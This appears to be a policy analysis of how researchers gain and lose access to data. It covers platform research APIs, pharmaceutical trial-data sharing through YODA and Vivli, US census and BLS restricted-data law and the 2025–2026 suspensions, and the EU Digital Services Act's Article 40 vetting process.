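Relying on one source also weakens a researcher's bargaining position. In what economists call hold-up, one side makes an investment that is worth much less elsewhere, and the other can then impose worse terms. Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture *Transaction Cost Economics*, explains that a buyer may start with many possible suppliers, but once the buyer and its chosen supplier have invested in equipment or skills that suit only each other, neither can switch without a loss. Their contract cannot cover everything that might happen, so one side may stop cooperating when a large disturbance raises the stakes. As an example of a bad decision, Williamson cites Boeing's choice to outsource the highly specialized fuselage of its 787 airliner. Boeing later took over the supplier's plant.

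A political scientist planning a study of online campaigning can choose among several platforms. Three years later, she has code written for one API, categories designed for that platform's posts, and a series of measurements that would be interrupted if she switched. The company has invested much less in her. The companies Williamson described depend on each other, so both would lose from a dispute, whereas Meta could lose most of CrowdTangle's users without much harm to its business. Those users had to apply again and accept tighter limits on downloads because nobody else could offer them the same access to Facebook data.

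Twitter's prices don't quite fit the hold-up explanation, although the price rise looks like an even clearer case of it. A company trying to get as much money as possible from dependent universities would have charged something they could pay. Twitter's main paid plans were far beyond most research budgets, which suggests that it was willing to lose the academics altogether.

Companies in this position can protect themselves with what Williamson calls credible commitments, such as audits, agreed ways to settle disputes, or something valuable that a party forfeits if it breaks the agreement. They can also bring the work in-house, as Boeing did. If neither is possible, they avoid specialized investments or don't make the deal. Universities can't buy platforms like Instagram, but alignment researchers can take jobs with AI developers. Others can use open-weight models, which they can keep, and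 some will choose a different research question.

### The threat of a law

Companies sometimes do voluntarily what they fear a law would otherwise make them do. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; a draft of an article published in 2000) models this for pollution. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they campaign, the firms lobby against them and the government sets a standard. Because campaigning takes time and money, consumers will settle for somewhat smaller cuts than a law would bring, so firms can profit by cutting just enough to keep them from organizing.

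How much the firms cut depends on how hard it is to organize a campaign against them. If it is very hard, the firms do nothing, because nobody threatens them. As it gets easier, they have to cut more to prevent one. But if it becomes too easy, prevention may cost so much that they would rather fight the law. Voluntary action is therefore most likely when the threat is serious but the firms still think they can prevent it.

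Maxwell and colleagues tested the link between the threat of regulation and pollution with data on US states from 1987 to 1992. They measured releases of 17 toxic chemicals per dollar of goods shipped by the seven industries that released most of them. Their stand-in for the threat was the share of each state's population that belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two environmental groups. Because pollution might itself affect membership, they used membership predicted from factors such as education and voting instead of the actual figure. States with higher predicted membership had significantly lower releases per dollar. Nationally, total releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 40% over the period.

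Membership is an imperfect measure of the threat of regulation, because a state with many environmentalists may also have customers and employees who press companies directly, even when no law is likely. Innes and Sam (2008) looked more closely at regulators by studying the 33/50 program, in which more than 1,200 firms promised the US Environmental Protection Agency that they would cut toxic emissions by more than the law required. They found evidence that firms joined because they expected lighter scrutiny, and that regulators did relax their scrutiny of participants. Firms were also more likely to join in states with larger environmentalist constituencies. Together, the two studies are good evidence that expected regulation can lead firms to act voluntarily, at least on pollution.

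A research API costs money every month and the company can switch it off, so the threat of regulation has to last as long as the program does. Maxwell and colleagues, writing about pollution control, assume that firms cannot undo their voluntary cuts, for example because they have built a cleaner process into the factory. That is reasonable for a factory, which may save little by removing equipment it has already paid for.

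A voluntary program can stop being worthwhile for a company even when its data remain just as useful to researchers. Suppose a company sees a 20% chance each year of a law that would cost it $10 million, and believes that a voluntary program halves that chance. The program is worth $1 million a year as insurance. If it also brings $300,000 of goodwill and costs $1.1 million to run, the company gains $200,000 a year by keeping it. If lawmakers lose interest and the chance of a law falls to 10%, the insurance is worth only $500,000, and the company loses $300,000 a year. If the law passes, the program has no insurance value because there is no longer anything to prevent.

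A law can still leave researchers better off if it requires more than the company had been giving them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) sets out how platforms must share non-public data with vetted researchers, and the Commission said the rules build on practices that companies had set up "on a voluntary basis". The people most at risk of losing access are those whom a voluntary program served and the law does not. Most newsrooms lost access when Meta replaced CrowdTangle, reportedly with the DSA in mind, but this one case does not establish that other companies cut their programs back to the legal minimum.

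Outside rules can also increase demand for a voluntary program. In *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research*, Borfitz (2022) expected this for Vivli, a nonprofit platform for clinical trial data, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began to require data-sharing plans from the researchers it funds.

### Programs that lasted

Clinical trial data are a useful test because drug companies have shared them voluntarily for more than a decade. The industry adopted data-sharing principles in 2013, after calls for more transparency about the safety and effectiveness of its drugs. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023) reports that Johnson & Johnson, in an effort to follow those principles, looked for an independent organization to handle requests. It chose the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project.

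*Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers get data through the project. They submit a proposal, and reviewers at Yale judge its scientific merit without knowing who sent it. The company, which also doesn't know who the applicant is, checks whether it has suitable data and can anonymize it. Yale makes the final decision. Approved researchers sign a renewable one-year agreement, then normally work on a secure platform from which they cannot download the data. Researchers pay nothing because the companies cover the whole cost.

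Johnson & Johnson's data have been available through Yale's YODA Project since October 2014. *The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project* (Ross, 2024) reports that researchers had made 385 requests by April 2024, and that Yale had approved 368 and rejected two. By January 2026 the project offered data from more than 500 trials and counted 215 publications, according to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*.

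The arrangement limits the company's risks and expenses. Johnson & Johnson generally withholds a trial's data until at least 18 months after the trial ends and regulators have approved the product, by which time the data are probably less useful to competitors. Researchers may not use the data for lawsuits or commercial purposes. Ross reports no privacy breaches or false safety scares, and says that replication studies have supported the original results. Yale also avoided preparing data that nobody wanted. By 2018 researchers had requested 68% of the trials it listed, while about 15% were used on platforms that prepared their data in advance. Johnson & Johnson now plans for sharing when it designs a trial, which should make each release cheaper.

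Ross helps lead YODA, and Johnson & Johnson funds it, so this is a friendly account of the program's effects. The company gets some goodwill in return. In *Ten years of YODA*, an anniversary page from November 2024, Johnson & Johnson celebrated 154 publications that had used its data. Companies also face outside pressure to keep sharing. Since July 2018, leading medical journals have required reports of clinical trials to include a data-sharing statement, so a company that stopped sharing would have to disclose that in its own papers.

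YODA's first partnership shows that independent control by Yale is not enough to keep a program going. The device maker Medtronic shared trial data on a single product, a protein used in spinal surgery. Yale had the final say there too, and researchers could download the files, which made them easier to use. But only four teams applied, none of them after January 2014, and Medtronic stopped offering the data in summer 2015. This fits the simple account well, since an unused program brings a company almost no benefit. Johnson & Johnson offered a much broader collection, and demand for it kept growing.

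YODA has survived partly because of restrictions that researchers dislike. Its ban on downloads reduces the risk that a leak will lead the company to stop sharing data. But some researchers struggled with the secure platform, and by 2018 investigators had abandoned 19 of the 82 projects with access because they lacked time or the necessary statistical skills. Meta's clean room also makes data harder to use, but it may help Meta keep offering the Content Library.

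The project still depends on very few companies. Its current partners are Johnson & Johnson and Kenvue, the consumer-products business that Johnson & Johnson spun off in 2023. Ross and colleagues warned in 2018 that the project needed sustainable funding, and Ross still listed this problem as unsolved in 2024.

Shared platforms depend less on any single company, because if one member leaves, researchers can still use the others' data. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, or CSDR, offered data from more than 3,460 trials by 13 drug companies in 2017, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *CSDR Expands Access to Data from 3,460 Clinical Trials* (2017). Vivli, another shared platform, started in 2018 and had contributed to 126 new research findings by November 2022. Vivli's *2025 Progress Report* (2025) announced a new European organization in Amsterdam.

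But a company can stop sharing data through a platform that is still running. The Trials Methodology Research Partnership, in its response to *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency’s “Consultation on proposals for legislative changes for clinical trials”*, notes that companies may refuse requests at both CSDR and Vivli, and that CSDR received fewer requests than expected. Bayer's data statement in *Functional assessment in patients with castration-resistant prostate cancer treated with darolutamide* commits it to sharing through Vivli and leaves decisions to an independent panel rather than to the company. *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* recommends stronger common practices across the industry and finds that companies already follow most of them, but in a fragmented way.

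These programs fit the cost-benefit account, but they don't show how much each part of it matters. Through YODA, drug companies share records of finished trials, under tight controls, in an industry that needs the trust of doctors and regulators. CrowdTangle gave journalists a daily view of a product that Meta was still running. Meta understandably found this harder to tolerate, so Yale's procedures alone don't explain why YODA has lasted longer.

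### Closures that make the news

The well-known cases are a biased sample. CrowdTangle's closure prompted a mass petition and a memorial website, while the closure of Medtronic's program got one sentence in a journal article. Programs that continue give reporters even less to write about.

Uneven press coverage can badly distort the apparent risk that a program will close. If 20 of 100 programs close, and the press covers half of the closures but only one in 20 of the survivors, readers will hear of ten closures and four survivors. They might conclude that 71% of programs fail, when the real figure is 20%. The bias can also run the other way, because small programs may close unnoticed while successful ones publish anniversary reports.

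To estimate how often programs close, researchers would have to list every program when it opens, including obscure ones, and track closures, cuts in scope and price increases for years. The studies of CrowdTangle, Twitter and YODA each follow one program or its users, and *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* reviews the literature and policies of one industry. None of them provides a closure rate, and it is unclear whether anyone has made a systematic count across industries.

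## Does the law keep census records open to researchers?

The law gives no researcher a right to US census records, and officials decide which outsiders may study them. Since 2018 it has required federal statistical agencies to use a common application process. The number of secure sites where outsiders can study census records has grown from one in 1994 to 37. But in June 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which works under much of the same law, suspended most outside access to its confidential data in a four-sentence notice.

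### How an outsider becomes temporary staff

The Census Bureau collects its data under Title 13 of the US Code. Section 9 forbids officials to use people's and firms' answers for anything except statistics, publish anything that identifies a person or business, or show individual reports to anyone but sworn officers and employees. On its own, the last rule would shut out university researchers.

Congress added a means of access when it amended the law in 1976. Under section 23(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 13—Census*, the Secretary of Commerce "may utilize temporary staff" to help the bureau do the work Title 13 authorizes, if they swear to obey section 9. The bureau uses this power to give academics Special Sworn Status, which in effect makes them temporary census workers for one approved project. Their duty of secrecy lasts for life, and those who disclose confidential information face the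 same penalties as regular employees, up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

The word "may" leaves the choice with officials. In *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), the Census Bureau says that nobody has a "right" to an appointment and that it swears people in to further its own agenda. Researchers sworn in as temporary staff have to assist the bureau's work, so a project that uses its data must also benefit its data programs. A study of poverty that would not benefit those programs has no clear legal basis, even if the public would learn a lot from it.

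### Tax records and other agencies' data

Some of the bureau's records come from tax returns, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) supplies. According to the Census Bureau, section 6103 of the tax code allows it to use this information only for certain programs, chiefly the population and economic censuses and related surveys. An economist who wants tax records to study how families respond to a tax cut therefore needs a project that also serves one of those programs. Everyone who works in a research center takes yearly training on tax data, even people who didn't request the data, because they might see some by accident.

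The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 (CIPSEA) covers statistical agencies more widely. The White House Office of Management and Budget describes its central tenet as a promise to people who supply information for statistics that agencies will keep it strictly confidential and use it only for statistics. The law also allows for outside "agents", who must agree in writing to obey the laws that protect an agency's information, according to the text published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). BLS admits academics on this basis, and explained in a 2023 notice that it must first sign a legal agreement with the researcher's institution.

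### The common application process

Researchers who needed data from several agencies used to face a different procedure at each one. In *M-23-04* (2022), OMB cites a federal commission's warning that this burdened applicants and could delay federally funded research. Congress responded with the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act), which amended CIPSEA.

Section 3583 of the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* uses "shall" rather than "may", so OMB must establish one application form, criteria for decisions, deadlines, an appeals process, and a public record of every application and its outcome. The head of each statistical agency must implement the process. Researchers now apply through a shared website hosted by the National Science Foundation (NSF). The older benefit test and limits on tax data still apply because, under NSF's *SAP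 Standard Review Criteria*, agencies consider the requirements of other laws and regulations as well as criteria such as whether a project has a statistical purpose.

Section 3582 comes closer to a duty to open the records. It directs each agency to expand access to its data, but only "to the extent practicable" and under regulations that OMB must write. Section 3581 requires other parts of government to share data with statistical agencies on request, again "to the extent practicable." Researchers benefit from that only if the statistical agencies then give them access.

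| Law | What it does for outside researchers | What a refused researcher can do under it |
|---|---|---|
| Title 13, section 9 | Forbids access for anyone who has not taken the oath | Nothing |
| Title 13, section 23(c) | Permits the Census Bureau to swear researchers in | Revise the project and ask again |
| Tax code, section 6103 | Permits the use of tax data, but only in certain statistical programs | Redesign the project to fit, or do without tax data |
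| CIPSEA, as passed in 2002 | Permits agencies to admit people who accept its rules in writing | Ask again; the right to appeal came in 2018 |
| Evidence Act, section 3583 | Obliges agencies to run the common process, but not to approve anyone | Appeal a refusal or a breach of the process |

The appeal is the closest these laws come to an enforceable right. A researcher can appeal if an agency refuses access, misses its deadline or ignores the published criteria. But a researcher who wins on procedure may only receive a second refusal, issued correctly this time. A court would probably be of limited help too, because it is hard to order an official to do something the statute only permits. The EU's rules for private platforms, by contrast, do create a duty to give access.

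Appeals also work best for individual applications. If an agency stops accepting applications altogether, researchers have no refusal to appeal. They could argue that closing the process is itself a breach, but section 3583 doesn't settle whether it is.

Approval alone does not give researchers access to the data. According to the Census Project's *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (2026), the agency that owns the data then starts collecting the information it needs to meet its security requirements.

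### From Boston to 37 centers

The first research data center outside the Census Bureau's headquarters opened in Boston in 1994, according to the New York City Independent Budget Office's *Changes in Federal Data Access* (2025). That was 18 years after Congress passed section 23(c), so legal permission alone was not enough to create a network. In February 2026 the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* put the number of centers at 37, an average increase of slightly more than one a year since 1994.

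A Federal Statistical Research Data Center, or FSRDC, is a locked room with terminals connected to the Census Bureau's servers. The terminals have no hard drives, and the bureau keeps no Title 13 or tax data files on the premises. Researchers may not bring in laptops or go online, even on their own phones. They run their analyses on the bureau's servers and can take results out only after a review to ensure that nobody could use them to identify a person or firm. Meta's clean room works similarly, but census researchers have accepted such conditions for three decades.

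Researchers accept the conditions of access because the records are so good. The Independent Budget Office gives the example of a team including Raj Chetty and John Friedman, who combined census records with 21 years of income tax returns to study how children's earnings and incarceration rates in adulthood varied with race, gender and their parents' income. In another project, David Card, Jesse Rothstein and Moises Yi used employers' earnings reports to follow workers who moved between industries. Both studies had to follow the same people over time, which is not possible with public tables.

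University partners do much to keep the network going. The Census Bureau runs the centers jointly with the research institutions that host them. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers Administrators*, each center has an administrator employed by the Census Bureau, whose tasks include taking payments from users. The Census Bureau therefore does not have to find all the space and money itself. A university that has built a secure room and recruited faculty who depend on it also has a reason to complain if the Census Bureau loses interest.

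The bureau also benefits from the arrangement. Researchers report on their progress each year, and when they finish they document their work and how it benefited the bureau. Voluntary programs depend on such a benefit, and section 23(c) requires it by admitting researchers only if they help the bureau. This requirement limits the questions researchers can ask, but it has probably also made the centers easier to defend inside the agency than a program that helped only outsiders.

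Strict rules about leaks also help protect the program, much as YODA's ban on downloads does. A researcher who takes out results without approval, even results the bureau would have approved, is suspended for a first offense and banned for life after a third. A center can be closed after two breaches within a year.

Other agencies gradually joined. BLS began offering some of its data through the centers in October 2016, starting with a pilot described in the Census Bureau's *BLS to Allow Data Access at RDCs*. The centers also support linking data from different agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Statistical System*. This has made the network more valuable, but the Census Bureau cannot promise access to another agency's records.

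### What the Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended

On June 9, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped taking applications for all its restricted data except the National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth, which follow groups of young Americans as they grow older. It also suspended access for everyone already using the other restricted data. Its *Notice of Suspension of some Restricted Data Access* (2025) gives "resource limitations" as the reason and no date for restoring access.

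The notice covered every route to the restricted-use data of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), although *Federal Data Are Disappearing as Statistical Agencies Face Budget Cuts* (Gibney and Brumfield, 2025) describes it as the loss of all but one of the datasets that BLS provided through the FSRDC program. BLS's *What Datasets are Available?* lists the youth surveys and two collections on workplace injuries at the centers, and others, such as the records behind consumer prices and job openings, only at the agency's own offices. The centers therefore seem to have lost little besides the injury records, and the larger loss was for people who used BLS's research rooms in Washington.

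The stated reason is believable. Every outside project takes BLS staff time, even when the work happens in a Census Bureau room, because BLS has to judge the proposal, negotiate with the university's lawyers and check the results before release. BLS was also cutting its own work because of a federal hiring freeze. Gibney and Brumfield report that in April and July 2025 it reduced data collection for the Consumer Price Index, the country's main measure of inflation. It therefore had an obvious reason to drop services for academics. President Trump's dismissal of the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, cannot explain the suspension, because he did not dismiss her until August.

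The administration disbanded volunteer panels of outside experts, including the BLS Data Users Advisory Committee, which left fewer people to hear objections. The law also did not address researchers whose projects BLS had approved and then interrupted for lack of resources. Because they had not been refused, a right to appeal a refusal was of no obvious use to them.

#### Has access returned?

On April 1, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reopened applications for its research file on fatal workplace injuries, almost ten months after suspending them. According to the bureau's *Reopening of CFOI Research File Applications* (2026), applications for everything else except the youth surveys remained suspended, again because of limited resources.

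The rest has probably reopened to applications since then. By June 16 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Restricted Data Access* carried a general invitation to apply and no longer mentioned a suspension. On August 28 the Bureau again described its restricted data as open to eligible researchers. But neither page states that the suspension is over, and such general descriptions are poor evidence because the Bureau's *Virtual Data Enclave (VDE)* offered access to "all restricted data" in March 2026, when most of the data were still closed to applicants.

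The way researchers reach the data has also changed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How to Apply*, successful applicants will work through this enclave, a remote desktop they can use on their own computers at an approved location on campus. This is an improvement for those who would otherwise have to travel to Washington.

But BLS allows up to three months to review a proposal and about three more to complete the legal agreement. If a researcher who lost access in June 2025 had to reapply in mid-June 2026, work might resume in mid-December, 18 months after it stopped. That gap would be more than a third of the four years BLS allows for a project in total.

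Other agencies besides BLS also cut back access while the Evidence Act's common process remained in place. The New York City Independent Budget Office found that by December 2025, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) and the federal survey on drug use and health had stopped accepting proposals for restricted data through the centers. The IRS's statistics division was taking no new proposals while it reconsidered its program, and data from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had become unavailable.

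### Staff, money and permission

The *2026 Midyear Update* by Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026), a report for the American Statistical Association, found that all 13 principal statistical agencies had lost staff since January 2025, and that six had lost at least a third. The budget column in the table below compares the amounts Congress approved for fiscal years 2024 and 2026, adjusted for inflation. The Census Bureau figure covers its regular surveys but not the 2030 census.

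| Agency | Change in staff, 2024 to mid-2026 | Change in budget | Outside access to restricted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | −19% | −8% | Centers stayed open |
| BLS | −20% | −4% | Mostly suspended in June 2025, partly reopened from April 2026 |
| NCES | −88% | −5% | Closed to new proposals by December 2025 |

In each case the agency lost a much larger share of its staff than of its budget. Congress had largely refused the deeper cuts the administration proposed. For 2026, the White House asked to cut BLS's budget by 8%, before inflation, but Congress raised it by 0.6%. Pierson and colleagues attribute the departures to executive branch decisions, such as dismissing newly hired employees, ordering staff back to the office and offering buyouts. An administration can therefore lose the staff who handle researchers' applications even when Congress has funded their jobs.

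A law that funds a statistical agency may not ensure that the money is spent. Congress gave the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) $315 million for 2025, but the Department of Education and the Office of Management and Budget then agreed that the center would spend $154 million, less than half. Pierson and colleagues believe this was unprecedented, though they heard from private sources that the center's parent institute had spent more of its 2025 money in May 2026.

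After inflation, BLS has about a fifth less money than in 2009, and it has had no increase large enough to modernize its main surveys. A program for outside researchers is easy to cut when money is short, because the public would notice a missing jobs report much sooner than research that was never done. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut BLS by another 6% and the Census Bureau's regular surveys by 9%, before inflation.

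The shortages affect people who still have access. In SSRS's *Voices from the Data Community 2026 Report* (2026), a survey of users of public federal data, respondents often complained that data tools were disrupted and that they couldn't get help. Staff cuts had made both problems worse. Most respondents were not FSRDC researchers, but FSRDCs depend even more on staff, because an employee must review results before anyone can publish them.

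Staffing shows some signs of recovery. BLS and the Census Bureau each advertised dozens of jobs in spring 2026, and the Census Bureau had 82 more employees in July than in June. But new recruits will need time to learn work that experienced people used to do. The Census Bureau's top research post, associate director for research and methodology, was vacant in July, and in February two acting co-directors were running the FSRDC program.

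### The order against statistical noise

Researchers can also keep their access but lose the ability to publish some results. Suppose a county has three employers with 900 workers in total, and the two that make furniture have 850. Anyone who sees both figures can subtract to learn that the third firm employs 50 people, which section 9 forbids the Census Bureau to reveal.

One solution is noise infusion, which changes the data or the results by small random amounts. The bureau might publish 908 and 839, and subtraction would then give a misleading 69. It could instead coarsen the figures, for example by reporting both as "500 to 999", or suppress the furniture total. Noise makes each number slightly wrong, while coarsening and suppression keep the published information true but reduce how much is published.

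On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce barred its Census Bureau from adding random noise to data to protect confidentiality. The Census Project's *June 2026 Census Project Update* (2026) reports that the order took effect immediately and limits the bureau to coarsening (publishing less detail) and suppression (withholding data). The order also applies to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces GDP figures.

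The likely result is less detail about small places and small groups. Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University told NPR, in a story Connecticut Public carried as *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, that the bureau might no longer be able to publish data for some counties with only a couple of hundred people. John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, expects a drastic loss of detail in the figures that states use to draw voting districts. He has a stake in the argument because he led the bureau's adoption of differential privacy, a mathematical method of adding noise. But some loss of detail does follow if the bureau may not add noise to small numbers, because it then has to withhold them or merge them with others.

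The department's concern about noise has some basis. Its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, said that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in official statistics, though she did not respond when NPR asked for examples. Many users had worried that noise would make the 2020 redistricting data useless, and Alabama sued to stop it. The case was later dropped, and states used the data to draw their maps. That experience supports limiting noise more than banning it.

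The order's effect on people working in a research center will depend on the kind of result they want to publish. Rounding counts as coarsening, and the handbook already points researchers to tools for rounding their output. An ordinary table of regression results, which describes thousands of people at once, should therefore be publishable much as before. The order is more likely to affect a researcher who wants to release separate estimates for hundreds of neighborhoods, because each estimate may rest on a few people. It is unclear how strictly the bureau will apply the order to outside researchers' results. If public tables do lose detail, more people will probably request the confidential records from an agency that has a fifth fewer staff.

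The order may also conflict with the law. OMB's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), a regulation under the Evidence Act, requires other federal agencies to support the statistical agencies in their core duties, including confidentiality. Pierson and colleagues point out that the regulation leaves each statistical agency to determine whether its security practices comply with the law, and requires its parent department to give it enough autonomy to set its own quality standards. They conclude that the order seems to undermine that authority directly. Their reading of the regulation looks right, but an agency's right to make its own technical decisions offers little protection if its leaders do not insist on it, and the Census Bureau had no permanent director in July 2026.

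A later administration could revoke the order as easily as the department imposed the ban, which took a single decision with little explanation and no public consultation.

### What Congress left to the agencies

The confidentiality rules stayed in force through the cuts of 2025 and 2026. Section 9 still barred officials from giving unsworn outsiders access to individual records or using the records for anything but statistics. Section 23(c) still allowed the Census Bureau to admit researchers, and the bureau did so. In June 2026, NSF's public list showed a new application to use the bureau's Annual Business Survey for two years. The SAP Program Management Office, which runs the application website, announced that the centers' annual research conference would be held in September at the University of Florida.

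Congress left most other things open, including how many people an agency must employ to handle applications, which datasets it must offer, and how long a suspension may last. Access can therefore differ greatly between agencies covered by the same law. The Census Bureau and BLS are both subject to the Evidence Act and both lost about a fifth of their staff, but the Census Bureau kept its centers open while BLS turned most researchers away.

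The comparison is rough because the Census Bureau has almost six times as many employees as BLS and can absorb losses more easily. The Census Bureau also had paying users, 37 centers backed by partner institutions, and projects that had to benefit its own work. BLS required projects to further its mission too, but it lacked a comparable network of hosts for most of its data, and much of the work took place in its own offices. The most plausible explanation is that shared costs and committed partners protected the Census Bureau's program at least as much as the statute did.

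Congress can fund access directly. In 2022 it authorized a trial of a National Secure Data Service, which aims to let researchers link and use data from across the government. Money for the trial went to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The center's program budget is the only one in the American Statistical Association's comparison to have gained purchasing power since around 2009. The service is still a demonstration project.

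## Has the EU's Digital Services Act given researchers dependable access?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has not yet given researchers dependable access. Unlike US census law, which only allows officials to admit researchers, it obliges the largest platforms to give them data. Some platforms now approve most requests for public posts, and in February 2026 a nonprofit won a court order against X. But by mid-September 2026, 46 months after the DSA entered into force, regulators had not approved any request for data that platforms do not publish.

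### Public and non-public data

Article 40 of the DSA treats public and non-public data separately. Paragraph 12 covers what anyone can see on a platform, such as posts and comments. The platform must supply this data "without undue delay", and in real time where that is technically possible. Researchers apply to the platform itself, which decides whether they qualify. They do not need a university post, but according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what the project needs.

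Paragraph 4 covers data that only the platform can see. The European Commission's examples include which posts individual users saw, what information the platform uses to personalize recommendations, and the results of tests of new features on some users. Applicants must meet the same conditions, and must also belong to a research organization and promise to publish their results free of charge. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, vets them and requests the data on their behalf.

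Under both paragraphs, the research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. Research on non-public data may also examine whether a platform's measures against these risks work.

About 25 platforms and search engines have these duties. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Researchers who lost access to Pushshift can therefore expect a legal route to Reddit's data.

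Paragraph 12 has applied since 2023, but paragraph 4 could not work until the Commission wrote a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the DSA left it to adopt.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| October 19, 2022 | The EU adopts the DSA |
| November 16, 2022 | The DSA enters into force |
| April 25 to May 31, 2023 | The Commission asks for evidence on access to non-public data and receives 133 responses |
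| 2023 | The public-data duty begins for the first platforms |
| February 17, 2024 | The DSA takes full effect |
| October 29 to December 10, 2024 | The Commission consults on draft rules and receives 109 responses |
| July 1, 2025 | The Commission adopts the delegated act |
| October 29, 2025 | The delegated act enters into force, and researchers can apply for non-public data |

Researchers therefore waited just over 35 months before they could even apply for non-public data. The earlier four-year example allowed 18 months for rule-making and applications together.

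### From application to delivery

Suppose a team at a Dutch university wants to know which political videos TikTok recommended to young people before an election. TikTok, like most large platforms, has its EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides whether to approve the team's request for data.

The team applies on a website that the Commission runs. It has to prove that every member belongs to a research organization, disclose its funding, describe the data, explain why it needs them and for how long, and show how it will keep them secure. It can apply to Coimisiún na Meán directly or go through the Dutch regulator, which adds a preliminary assessment. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers in the EU to apply through the regulator in their own country because it expects many applications.

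Within the next 80 working days (about 16 weeks), Coimisiún na Meán must either send TikTok a "reasoned request", a formal demand for the data, or tell the team why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date. The reasoned request sets the start and end dates for access and how the team will receive the data. For sensitive records, this may be through a secure environment similar to Meta's clean room.

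TikTok cannot simply refuse a request for data. It can ask the regulator to amend the request if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would create a significant vulnerability, for example by exposing confidential information. It must then propose an alternative, as Klinger, Ohme and Seiling explain in *Open Sesame?* (2026). Commercial interests may justify stricter security conditions but do not automatically justify a refusal.

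If TikTok disagrees with the regulator's decision on the amendment, it has five working days to ask for mediation and must pay for it. The regulator may decline. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days to choose a mediator and begin, and then at most 40 to reach an agreement. If they fail, the regulator's decision stands.

TikTok must then deliver the data by the date in the request, along with codebooks and any other documents the team needs to understand the data. TikTok cannot require the team to delete the data or prevent the team from using standard analytical tools, unless the regulator included such limits in the request. As written, these terms are much better than those of the Meta Content Library, which deletes researchers' files every month.

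A request that goes through every stage could take 145 working days (80 + 5 + 20 + 40), or nearly seven months. That excludes any extension and the time needed to decide on the amendment and deliver the data. The platform can also go to court. The Irish law firm Matheson advises in its guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, that a platform that thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data may have to challenge the request as soon as it arrives. Matheson also notes that the regulator can withdraw access later if researchers stop meeting the conditions.

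Under Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), in the Law Reform Commission's updated text, the regulator "may designate" someone who meets the conditions as a vetted researcher. US census law also uses the word "may", but the Irish regulator probably has much less freedom than the Census Bureau, because it is applying an EU regulation that takes precedence over Irish law and it must give reasons when it turns an application down.

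The Commission is ultimately responsible for making platforms comply. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and add daily penalties if the company still does not comply.

### What happened to the first requests

Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that Commission official Victor Alamercery said no researcher had yet obtained access but regulators were getting closer to granting it.

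Four months later they had still approved nobody, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a talk on September 16. Bruns summarized the talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). It is unclear how many applications had arrived by then, or whether regulators have approved any since.

By the time Weller spoke, every application in the May count was at least 80 working days old. Regulators must therefore have rejected each one, sent it back, extended its deadline or missed the deadline. Weller described several rounds of questions before regulators would consider an approval. The number of applications is a poor excuse, since 49 in 29 weeks is fewer than two a week. But most of them probably ended up at an Irish agency that was doing this work for the first time.

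#### A rejected application

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were among the first to apply for access under the Act. In *If at first you don't succeed*, they describe their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities. The team wanted to study how people made money from political content on TikTok, after hidden influencer marketing and political livestreams seemed to have given some candidates an unfair advantage in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably supply, and for non-public material such as posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines.

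The team applied through the Dutch regulator on October 28, 2025, the day the website opened. Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application on February 19, 2026, because it failed five of the seven conditions. The researchers had not proved their status or said enough about their independence from commercial interests. They also had not justified the data and time period they asked for, shown that they could keep the data secure, or explained what they could publish without exposing personal information.

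Some of the problems were with paperwork. The team could not prove its status because its documents were in a language other than English or Irish, the only two the Irish regulator accepts. The objections about security and the choice of data were more substantial. Goanta and Iamnitchi had relied on the standards that had won them research grants, and concluded that an Article 40 application is closer to a legal filing than to a grant proposal. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

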